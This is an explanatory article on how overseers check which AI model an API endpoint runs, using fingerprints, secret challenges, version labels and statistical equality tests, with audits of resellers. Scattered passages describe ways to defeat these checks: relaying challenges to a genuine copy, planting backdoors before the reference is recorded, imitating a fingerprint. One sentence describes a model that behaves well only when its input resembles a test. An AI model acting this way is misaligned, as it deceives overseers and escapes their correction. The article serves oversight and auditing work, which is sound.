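# Secret challenges, fingerprints and canaries for checking which AI model is answering

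## What it means to check a model's identity

Checking a model's identity means finding out which AI model produced a network service's answers. Most people and companies use large language models through such services, sending text to a web address and getting text back while the model stays on someone else's computers. The check matters to anyone who relies on an earlier finding about a model, such as a regulator who certified it or a company that tested it before building a product on it.

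Suppose an overseer, such as a safety auditor, examined and approved a model last month, and a service now offers a model under the same name. The overseer sends a question to that name and gets a sensible reply. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), nothing in this exchange proves that the named model wrote the answer, because the name only routes the request. Whoever runs the service (the host) decides what answers requests sent to that address (the endpoint). At best, the overseer has a reference model, meaning the model in its approved state, a trusted copy of it, or a record of how it answered. The overseer must compare the endpoint with that reference from the outside.

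### From weights to answers

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. It reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the model uses the text so far to compute a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Software then converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

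A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the pick is. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of picking token i is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with scores 2 and 1. At temperature T = 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At T = 0.5 they are 88% and 12%, and as T approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 100%. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of its probability at T = 1, here −0.31 and −1.31. Log-probabilities give more information than the text because they show how likely the second token was, but many hosts withhold them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned them on request.

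A host or developer can change how a model behaves in several ways while keeping its name. Fine-tuning trains the model further, often on a small set of examples, and changes its weights. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 cuts the memory for a 70-billion-weight model from about 140 gigabytes to about 70, and it changes the answers slightly. A system prompt is text that the host places before the user's message, and editing it can change behaviour a great deal without changing the weights.

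An unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. Sampling at ordinary temperatures causes this, and setting the temperature to zero does not fully prevent it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its fast routines choose the order of additions according to the batch's size. The order affects the result because computers keep a limited number of digits: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The server would give identical results for exactly the same batch, but users can't control who else is sending requests. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that when two tokens nearly tie, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and everything after that token may then diverge. *Same Request,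 Different Answer* (2026) removed the effect of batching by sending requests one at a time, and still found divergence when the server reused stored calculations from earlier text. Quantization made that divergence worse.

This variation is easy to see in practice. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) asked two versions of the GLM model eight questions, three times each, on the vendor's own endpoint. In 14 of the 16 combinations of question and version, the three answers were not all the same. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that each token's log-probability fluctuated around its average. Hosts can suppress much of this variation with serving software that keeps the order of additions fixed, as described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). But an overseer usually cannot require hosts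 to do this, and so has to compare patterns over many answers rather than treat one changed answer as evidence of a changed model.

### Keys, hashes and commitments

Challenge-response authentication is a well-established method in computer security for confirming who is at the other end of a connection. Two parties share a secret key k. The verifier sends a new random number r, and the other party returns f(k, r), where f is a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. The verifier does the same calculation and compares the results. The key never crosses the network, and someone who recorded every earlier exchange can't use them to answer a new challenge, because r is different each time.

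Hash functions and commitments also recur throughout the subject. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256, and nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same value. Changing one bit in one weight gives the file a completely different hash. A commitment uses a hash to fix a secret now and reveal it later. The simplest version joins the secret message m to a random string s and publishes the hash of the two together. When the person who made the commitment later reveals m and s, anyone can recompute the hash. That person cannot swap in another message, since that would require a second input with the same hash. The random string prevents readers from finding the message early by hashing every plausible one, which matters because short test questions are easy to guess. An overseer can commit in this way to a set of questions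 and expected answers before testing begins.

### Why a model is not a key holder

Challenge-response authentication works only if nobody but the rightful party can use the key. A bank card keeps its key in a chip that computes with the key but does not reveal it. A model's weights have no such protection from the host, who holds them as ordinary files and can read, copy and alter anything in them.

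Suppose a developer trains a model to answer a secret phrase with a secret word. In a relay, the host keeps one genuine copy running to answer whatever looks like a challenge and sends all other traffic to a cheaper model. The right word then shows that the host has access to a genuine copy, but not that this copy answers the other traffic. The host can also fine-tune the model, and the secret word may well survive while other behaviour changes. A secret challenge suits a bank, which only needs to know that a card is present, but an overseer needs to know what else the model will do.

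Hashes have the same limitation. An overseer who has the weights file can hash it and compare the result with the expected one. Over a network, the host reports the hash, and it can report the right one whatever model is running. Preventing this takes something like attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the weights it has loaded.

An overseer who can see only the model's answers must therefore keep secret which questions it will ask and which features of the answers it will check. The secret lasts as long as the host cannot tell a challenge from ordinary use.

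### Four questions under one name

"Is this the same model?" can mean at least four things, and published papers differ on which meaning they use. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) defines identity as model family plus size, and explicitly does not count a drop from 16-bit to 4-bit weights as a substitution. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, list a quantized copy among the substitutes that an audit should catch. A host serving an 8-bit copy of the right model would therefore be substituting under the second definition but not the first, which matters when comparing the two papers' accuracy figures.

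The loosest check tests whether the endpoint runs a model from the expected family, such as Llama or Qwen. A stricter one tests whether it runs the expected weights, bit for bit, and a still stricter one tests whether the whole configuration matches. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026), the configuration covers weights, system prompts, document retrieval, tools, safety filters, sampling settings, serving software, hardware and routing. An endpoint that passes a stricter check also passes the looser ones, but one that passes a looser check may fail a stricter one.

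The software and settings around a model can change its answers while its weights stay the same. In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. That instruction coincided with a 3% drop in one of the company's evaluations. The underlying API was unaffected, so the model would have passed a test of its weights throughout.

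Checking a model's identity is different from checking for tampering, which depends on who changed the model and with what authority. A mismatch does not prove tampering, because developers ship authorised updates. A perfect match does not rule it out either. If someone planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on) before the overseer recorded the reference, the endpoint will still match while containing the backdoor.

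Ristea and Mavroudis define two terms that help with the configuration question. A *resolution* is a mapping from identifiers to system configurations, in which some identifiers may lead nowhere. An identifier has *referential stability* over some context, such as a period of time, a region or a group of users, if it leads to the same configuration at every observation in that context. They compare this to Git, which programmers use to track versions of code. A Git branch name moves to new versions as the code changes, while a commit hash, which Git computes from the content, always refers to the same version. Names of hosted models behave like branch names. Ristea and Mavroudis found that even dated, supposedly frozen names behaved this way when they examined the configuration labels that OpenAI attaches to its answers.

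So anyone who says "model M refuses dangerous requests" is claiming both that someone tested a configuration and it refused, and that the system now reachable as M is that configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim *bound* when its identifier is stable over the context in which people will use the claim, and *unbound* otherwise. An unbound claim may be true of the system that someone tested, but nobody can go back to that system to check.

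An identifier fails this definition if it leads to "more than one materially different configuration". The weakness is that the result depends on how one interprets "materially". Hardware is on the list of components, and a different graphics card changes the rounding. If every such change counted, I doubt that any large commercial service would stay stable for a day. An overseer has to decide which differences matter before running a test, because the answers alone are not enough to decide this.

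### Stating the test

Since answers vary, the comparison is statistical, and Cai and colleagues state it in the usual form. Let π be the distribution from which the overseer draws prompts. For a prompt x and answer y, let P_spec(y|x) be the reference model's probability of giving that answer and P_actual(y|x) the endpoint's. The null hypothesis and its negation are

H₀: P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every x drawn from π

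H₁: P_actual(y|x) ≠ P_spec(y|x) for some x drawn from π.

The overseer collects answers from both sides, measures the distance between them, and rejects H₀ if the distance is larger than chance would plausibly produce. The false-alarm rate is the probability of rejecting when the host is honest. Power is the probability of rejecting when the model has changed. For a given number of queries, lowering the false-alarm rate reduces power. This trade-off matters most in continuous monitoring, because a test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run every hour for a year on an honest host, will produce about 88 false alarms.

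A failure to reject H₀ is weak evidence of identity unless the test had good power against the change in question. Cai and colleagues describe a host who sends a share p of requests to the genuine model and the rest to a cheap one. The endpoint's answers then follow the mixture p·P_spec + (1 − p)·P_alt, which gets harder to distinguish from P_spec as p approaches 1. Power can also be low when a change affects very few prompts. H₁ only requires a difference for some x, so a backdoor triggered by one rare phrase makes it true, but prompts drawn at random will almost never contain that phrase.

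Rejection is also ambiguous, because it can have several causes. Chauvin and colleagues deliberately do not distinguish between fine-tuning, a new system prompt and new graphics cards, because any of them could disrupt someone's application. Their follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), states the null hypothesis as equality of the weights, but its test still uses only tokens. A rejection therefore means that something in the configuration probably changed, and it takes further evidence to work out what changed and whether anyone was entitled to change it.

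Some prompts are far more sensitive than others to a change of model, so an overseer can use fewer queries by choosing those prompts. A canary input is one whose recorded answer is likely to change if the model does. Confusingly, "canary" also has an unrelated use in AI, for the unique marker strings that makers of test sets insert into their files. A model that can reproduce such a string has probably trained on the test, but this does not identify the model behind an endpoint.

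### Where the trouble comes from

Ristea and Mavroudis treat routine maintenance as the baseline case, and the best-known example is OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out an update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began returning to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The name GPT-4o therefore covered at least three configurations in under a week. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Nobody intended to deceive anyone, but for a few days an evaluation of GPT-4o from the week before no longer described the model people were using.

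Drift can also be accidental and affect only some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes serving bugs in August and September 2025. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August with 0.8% of requests and reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a routine change in load balancing. Anthropic's own evaluations did not capture the degradation users reported. An outside tester would also have struggled to detect it. At a rate of 0.8%, a hundred independent requests have only a 55% chance of including a misrouted one. These requests were not independent, because a user who landed on the wrong server tended to stay there, so some testers would have seen the fault repeatedly and others never.

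A host can save money by running a smaller or more heavily quantized model than the one the customer pays for. How often this happens seems to vary a good deal between services. *Forty Questions* (2026) checked 96 endpoints and matched 92 to the advertised model. Of the other four, one was a substituted model, one was consistent with a different reasoning setting, and two remained unexplained. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a survey of services that resell access to leading models, in which 45.8% of 24 endpoints failed an identity check, and one offered GPT-5 while running the far smaller GLM-4-9B. The two rates are not directly comparable because the methods differed as well as the hosts, but buying from a reseller does look riskier.

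An intruder or insider who wants a particular change in a model's behaviour may need to alter very little. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and video games. xAI said an employee had changed the bot's instructions without going through the company's review process (Newsday, 2025). It had also blamed an employee for an unapproved edit that February, which told Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that a third episode, in July, was caused by an update that pulled in obsolete instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. By xAI's account, the instructions were at fault each time, so checking the model's weights would not have revealed the problem. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck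 thought that someone had hard-coded the May response and made a mistake that caused the topic to come up far more often than intended. A more careful edit might have gone unnoticed for much longer. After the May episode xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, but publishing them doesn't prove that the running service uses the same text.

The model itself can also cause trouble. A capable model working as an agent on its host's systems could in principle alter the routing, the prompt or the weights. The overseer can treat it as another insider and apply the same tests. It is harder to catch an unaltered model that behaves well whenever its input resembles a test and differently the rest of the time. The mistake was approving that model, and an identity check can't find it because the model is the reference and will match on every comparison.

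## Self-reports, version labels and behavioural fingerprints

The simplest identity check is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues tested this on four open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 72B) and an 8-bit copy of each. They asked every model questions like "Who are you?" and "Who developed you?" 500 times and searched the answers for the names of model families and developers. The answers included a family and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind, but nothing more specific. When the researchers asked directly about size or precision, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time, and often refused or made up a figure.

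A host can also change the answer with one line of text. Cai and colleagues gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen a system prompt telling them that they were LLaMA, made by Meta AI. This sharply reduced how often the models named themselves correctly, although some occasionally contradicted the prompt. One replied that Mistral AI had trained it, not Meta AI. A correct name therefore doesn't rule out substitution. A wrong name doesn't prove it either, because an honest host may rename a model for ordinary reasons, such as offering a branded assistant.

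### The host's version label

Some hosts attach a version label to each answer. OpenAI's is a short code in a field called system_fingerprint, which, despite its name, is not based on the model's behaviour. OpenAI says in its documentation that the code identifies the configuration that served the request, and advises developers to treat a change in it as a sign that the system has changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether an overseer could rely on these codes. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they repeatedly sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names, from the same account and internet address, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. They collected 69,600 codes, 11,600 for each name. The number of distinct codes ranged from 37 for gpt-4o-2024-05-13 to 223 for gpt-4.1. No code appeared in more than 18.8% of the answers under any name, so two randomly chosen requests to the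 same name would return the same code less than a fifth of the time.

Since the researchers held everything on their own side constant, the variation came from OpenAI's side. OpenAI doesn't publish what the codes mean, and many of them may only reflect different servers, so we can't conclude that the weights changed 223 times. The codes did carry some information. The names gpt-4o and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 shared 121 codes, which fits OpenAI's statement that the undated name pointed to the August version, while two of the other dated names shared no codes with any other name. But an overseer who sees an unfamiliar code can't tell whether anything important has changed. OpenAI has now deprecated the field and left it out of its newer interface. A dishonest host could also attach whatever code the overseer expects, just as it could report the right hash.

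### How behavioural fingerprinting works

The alternative is to look for patterns in the answers. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "fingerprint" for characteristics a model already has and "watermark" for signals someone has embedded on purpose. Other researchers use the terms less consistently. One paper calls training a model to respond to a secret trigger "instructional fingerprinting", and another calls it "backdoor watermarking". Liu and colleagues also note that conclusions from fingerprints are generally probabilistic and carry no cryptographic guarantee.

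To make a fingerprint, the overseer sends a set of queries to models whose identity is certain, such as copies on its own computers. It then either trains a classifier, a program that learns to name the model behind a set of answers, or records how often each model gives each answer. It later sends the same queries to the endpoint and checks which known model the new answers most resemble, or whether they are close enough to those of the model the host advertises.

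The choice of queries matters a great deal. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, looked for queries with two properties. Different model versions should answer them differently, and a single version should answer them in much the same way whatever system prompt, temperature or surrounding software the host uses. Let M_v(q) be version v's answer to query q, let s and s′ be two such setups, and let d measure the distance between answers. A good query makes the average of

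d(M_v(q), M_v′(q)) over pairs of versions v and v′

large, and the average of

d(s(M_v(q)), s′(M_v(q))) over pairs of setups s and s′

small.

Asking a model about itself can help to identify it even when the answer is false, as long as the model gives the same false answer consistently. Phi-3-mini answers that it is GPT-4 and SOLAR-10.7B answers that it is GPT-3, probably because their training data included other models' output. Pasquini and colleagues also used harmful requests, because models refuse in characteristic words, as well as questions such as "Is climate change real?" and sentences that mix several languages. They started with about 50 queries and kept the eight that worked best together.

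They then collected answers from 42 model versions, each in 75 different setups, and trained a small neural network on them. They tested it with system prompts and other components that had not appeared in training. The network identified the right version 95.3% of the time from eight answers and about 90% of the time from three. These results date from 2024, so anyone using the method today has to add the models released since.

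This network is a closed-set classifier, so it always outputs one of the 42 names it learned, even if the endpoint runs a different model. Pasquini and colleagues also built an open-set version, which converts the answers into a list of numbers and finds the closest entry in a database. Users can add a model to the database without retraining the network. The open-set version was right 91% of the time for models seen in training and 81% for models that the researchers had only added to the database. A further classifier, meant to recognise models in neither group as new, was just over 82% accurate.

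### Writing style

A classifier can also identify a model from ordinary prose. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained to tell apart several models' answers to the same prompts. It worked almost as well after the researchers randomly shuffled the words in each answer, which means that much of the signal comes from word choice rather than word order.

Cai and colleagues report that classifiers of this kind reach about 98% accuracy between different models and about 80% between larger and smaller models of the same series. They then tested whether the classifiers could tell four models from their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 training answers from each version. Across 32 combinations of model, 8-bit format and classifier, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, when guessing would give 50%. This check therefore would not detect a host that quantizes the right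 model to save memory.

### Suffixes that force a chosen answer

In *TRAP*, an early method, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) tried to identify a model from a single answer. They asked models for a random four-digit number and added a string of seemingly meaningless tokens to the request. They found the string by computer search, repeatedly swapping tokens to make the reference model more likely to answer with one particular number. Other models should answer with a different number. The search requires the reference model's weights, but the test requires only the endpoint's answer.

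The three reference models gave the target number 95% to 100% of the time, and other models at most 0.2% of the time. Longer targets reduced false matches further but were harder to elicit. Llama-2-7B gave the right five-digit number only 77% of the time. The method could distinguish a model with 7 billion weights from one with 13 billion in the same family. However, it worked poorly under some system prompts, and a host could detect the strings with a filter for improbable text.

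Gubri and colleagues also tried leaving out the string and asking each model for a random four-digit number 10,000 times. Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B always answered 1234. Llama-2-13B always answered 4529 under its default system prompt, but gave different numbers under other system prompts. A model's most common answer is therefore a poor fingerprint, because several models may share it and a new system prompt may change it.

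### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Asking many such questions and recording how often each answer comes up works much better. In *One Token Is Enough*, published in July 2026, Tomáš Bruckner gave 165 models on OpenRouter ten trivial requests, including ones for a random number, a random city, a favourite colour and a coin flip. He wrote each request in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, making 40 prompts. Most models answered each prompt 30 times at temperature 1, and the most expensive ones 15 times. The 326,047 answers cost $34.44.

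The models' random choices were biased, and the bias differed from model to model. When asked in English for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

Bruckner compared models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of answer frequencies P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

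JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/M(x)).

It equals 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the two models have no answers in common. As an example with invented frequencies, suppose an overseer expects model A but suspects the host has switched to a cheaper model B. The overseer asks the endpoint for a random number 30 times and gets 42 fourteen times, 37 ten times and 57 six times.

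| Answer | Model A | Model B | Endpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 50% | 100% | 47% |
| 37 | 30% | 0% | 33% |
| 57 | 20% | 0% | 20% |

To compare A with B, the overseer first averages their frequencies, which gives 75%, 15% and 10%. The sum for A is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.15) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.1) = 0.21, and the sum for B is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.42. The distance between A and B is half the total, 0.31, so this question separates the two models well. The same calculation gives the endpoint a distance of 0.001 from A and 0.34 from B. The endpoint therefore resembles A, but so would a third model with similar answer frequencies. Averaging the distance over many questions makes such a coincidence less likely.

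Real answers are noisier than this. When Bruckner split each model's answers to a question into two halves, the median distance between the halves was 0.075, compared with 0.489 between halves from different models. To test how well the method verifies a claimed identity, Bruckner averaged the distances over questions and accepted the claim if the average fell below a threshold. At the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors, the error rate (called the equal error rate) was 7.3% with all 40 combinations, 10.6% with eight and 23.3% with one. The eight-combination test needs about 120 one-word answers.

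An error rate of 7.3% is still high for routine checks. If 4 out of 100 endpoints ran the wrong model, the test would flag 3 or 4 of them, along with about 7 that ran the right model, so roughly two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

Errors are probably also more common when the reference comes from a different host. The median distance was 0.140 between two samples from one deployment, 0.227 between two hosts serving the same model, and 0.463 between different models. The distance between GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 on OpenAI's service was 0.392. Quantization or an update could explain such gaps without any dishonesty, but an overseer who saw only the distance might well conclude that the model had been swapped.

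This method was much worse at recognising a model's family than at verifying the exact model. The nearest other model belonged to the right family only 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Further training can erase the resemblance. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models, derived from Llama 3.3, was closer to several Qwen models than to any Llama. Surprisingly, Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was only 0.141 from a Qwen3 model, about as close as two samples of one model. Bruckner reports this as an anomaly and doesn't accuse anyone of deception.

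The method's error rates don't apply to models that always reason before answering, which Bruckner excluded because their answers come from a different process. Bruckner argues that an overseer could keep rewording the questions to stop a host from recognising them, but did not test whether the fingerprint still works after rewording. If it doesn't, the overseer would have to record new reference answers for every new wording.

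### The shadow API audit

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied LLMmap to what they call shadow APIs. These services sell indirect access to proprietary models such as GPT-5, including in countries that the developers do not serve, and do not document where they send requests. The researchers started with code from papers at two 2024 conferences, then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same services. They found 17 services, which 187 research papers had used, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had shut down when the paper was written.

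Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three services between September and December 2025, 24 endpoints in total. They added 18 models to LLMmap's list, bringing it to 60. The table shows which model each endpoint's answers most resembled. "Distant" means that the label was right but the answers were more than 1.25 times as far from the stored fingerprint as the official service's answers.

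| Model sold | Service A | Service E | Service H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | as sold | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | as sold |
| GPT-5-mini | as sold, distant | as sold | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | as sold |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | as sold, distant | as sold | as sold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | as sold | as sold | as sold |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | as sold, distant | Gemma 2 9B |
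| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | as sold | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven endpoints failed the fingerprint check, which gives the 45.83% rate that *AgentProv* cites, and another three were distant. In four of the failures, the answers resembled a larger or newer model from the same developer, which does not look like a host cutting costs. OpenAI charges five times as much for GPT-5 as for GPT-5-mini, so a service would have little reason to supply GPT-5 instead, and a classifier error seems more likely. Only four failures pointed to a different developer's model.

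Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on six endpoints they set up themselves, three honest and three substituted. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. At that false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one failure on average, so chance alone doesn't explain eleven failures. But every model in this trial was on LLMmap's list, and a real service may run one that isn't.

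The GPT-5 endpoints at services A and E may have been running a stronger model that was missing from the list, with GLM-4-9B only the nearest label. On the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. GLM-4-9B has only 9 billion weights, and when Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, it solved about 3% of the problems. They suggest that a substitute can sometimes perform about as well as the claimed model on standard tests, but a model this small is unlikely to come so close. The endpoints' answers were also much further from the stored fingerprint than those of the official GPT-5.

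Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite problem. All three services passed its fingerprint check, but its accuracy on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, averaged 36.95% on them, compared with 83.82% on the official service. On a legal test it was 40 to 43 points lower. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model but cut its reasoning to save money, though they couldn't confirm this. The services also appeared safer than the official one, so anyone using them to assess Gemini's safety would have underestimated the risk. Under one attack designed to bypass refusals, the official model scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the three services scored about 0.67.

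Across the 24 endpoints, neither a fingerprint mismatch nor the price predicted how much accuracy an endpoint lost. When the researchers left out the three Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints, mismatched endpoints lost about 8 points more than the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

Zhang and colleagues say that a difference in accuracy, safety or speed shows that an endpoint does not reproduce the official service, but not why. They claim evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and even then they say the match "supports but does not prove" which model is running. If a service sells one model and its fingerprint matches another, they call this a deceptive model claim, but they draw no conclusion about the operator's intentions. They also ran model equality testing, which checks statistically whether two sets of answers come from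 the same distribution, and the results broadly agreed with the fingerprints.

### Why a match does not rule out tampering

If an intruder fine-tunes Llama 3 70B to insert a backdoor, a closed-set classifier will probably still report Llama 3 70B, because the altered copy isn't on its list and the original is probably the nearest match. LLMmap's results suggest how easily this could happen. Llama 3 70B had the lowest accuracy of the 42 versions, at about 85%, mainly because the classifier confused it with Smaug, a fine-tuned version from Abacus.AI. Pasquini and colleagues could measure this confusion because Smaug was on their list, but an overseer can't add an intruder's version in advance. The intruder could also train another model to imitate the expected fingerprint.

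Fingerprints can miss changes behind a single model name partly because of how they are designed. Pasquini and colleagues chose queries that a model answers in the same way under different system prompts, which helps to identify it inside an unfamiliar application. But the fingerprint should also barely change if someone replaces the system prompt with a harmful one. Ristea and Mavroudis make a similar point about methods for telling models apart, which pool many answers to average out variation within a model and so typically miss changes behind a single name.

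Many fingerprinting methods help developers recognise stolen copies of their models. A thief may fine-tune or compress a copy to disguise it, so Liu and colleagues judge a method partly by whether the fingerprint survives such changes. That robustness is a disadvantage for an overseer looking for tampering, because the altered model will still pass the check.

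## Statistical tests that an endpoint serves the claimed model

A fingerprint classifier names the known model that an endpoint most resembles, so a slightly altered copy usually passes. An overseer who needs to know whether the expected version is running can use a stricter test, which checks whether the endpoint's answers could have come from the reference model. This test doesn't require a list of possible substitutes. In principle, it can detect any change that affects the answers, including quantization, further training and a new system prompt. It can also flag harmless differences, because they affect the answers too.

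### Comparing two sets of answers

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treated checking an endpoint's model as a two-sample test, a standard tool in statistics. The auditor picks a set of prompts, typically 25, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both the endpoint and the reference model, using the same settings. In the main trials, the prompts were fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, and the models continued each one for up to 50 tokens.

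The test first needs a measure of how alike two answers to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which answers y and y′ have the same token, and call this the Hamming kernel:

k(y, y′) = Σ_i 1{y_i = y′_i}.

The distance between the reference distribution P and the endpoint's distribution Q is then the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD(P, Q) = E_PP[k] + E_QQ[k] − 2 E_PQ[k].

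E_PP is the average over pairs of reference answers, E_QQ is the average over pairs of endpoint answers, and E_PQ is the average over pairs with one answer from each side. If the reference and endpoint answers come from the same distribution, the three averages differ only by chance, and the MMD is close to zero.

Suppose the reference model replies "the red fox", "the red hen" and "the old fox", and the endpoint replies "a grey fox", "a grey hen" and "a red fox". Counting each word as a token, the three reference pairs match in 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 1.67. The endpoint's pairs have the same average. The nine mixed pairs match in a total of 7 positions, an average of 0.78. The MMD is 1.67 + 1.67 − 2 × 0.78 = 1.78.

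To judge whether 1.78 is large, the overseer uses a permutation test, which pools the six answers, shuffles the labels and recalculates the MMD. There are ten ways to divide six answers into two groups of three. The real division gives the largest MMD, and the next largest is 0.67. The p-value is the share of divisions with an MMD at least as large as the real one, here 1 in 10. That is the lowest p-value possible with three answers on each side, so the test can't reject at the usual 5% level. Four answers on each side allow 35 divisions and a p-value as low as 0.03. Real audits use hundreds of answers and a random sample of the possible shuffles.

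The Hamming kernel compares answers one position at a time, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. If one model answers "red fox" or "grey hen" equally often, and another answers "red hen" or "grey fox" equally often, their MMD is exactly zero although they never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because the alternatives did worse. A kernel that counts only identical answers would detect any difference given enough samples, but long answers are so rarely identical that it is almost useless on a small sample.

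### Power and the 2024 survey

With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized copies and copies whose host had watermarked the text. Power varied widely between models. The test detected 8-bit copies of the two 70-billion-weight Llama models every time, but detected the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B 79% of the time and that of Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of the time. It flagged the 8-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B in 6% of trials, the same rate as for the unaltered model. Fine-tuning was easier to detect. One pass through 1,000 training examples was enough for a power above 50%, even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia.

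In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models at nine hosts. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as faithful, so an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from both. Eleven failed: all four at Perplexity, all four at Amazon, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. Each audit cost at most a dollar. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, and it solved none of the problems on a coding test where the original solved 17%. But Amazon's copy of the same model also failed the audit, and it solved 19%. A failed test therefore shows only that the answers differ, and the overseer has to check separately whether they are worse.

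These results describe the services more than two years ago. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that Together received no results before publication.

### Ranking each answer against a local copy

An overseer who has the reference model's weights can learn more from each answer by scoring it with that model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) scores an answer by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. The reference model's most probable next token has rank 1, the second most probable has rank 2, and so on, so unusual word choices raise the score.

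The overseer takes 100 ordinary user prompts, gets one answer to each from the endpoint, and generates 100 answers to each on a local copy of the reference model. If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 83 of the 100 local ones, its percentile is 0.83. When the endpoint runs the same model, its answers are as likely to land at one percentile as at another, so the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute that often picks tokens the reference model ranks low will push them towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness. With the n percentiles in increasing order r₁ to r_n, it is

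ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)².

For four prompts, the percentiles 0.15, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 give ω² = 0.02, while 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61.

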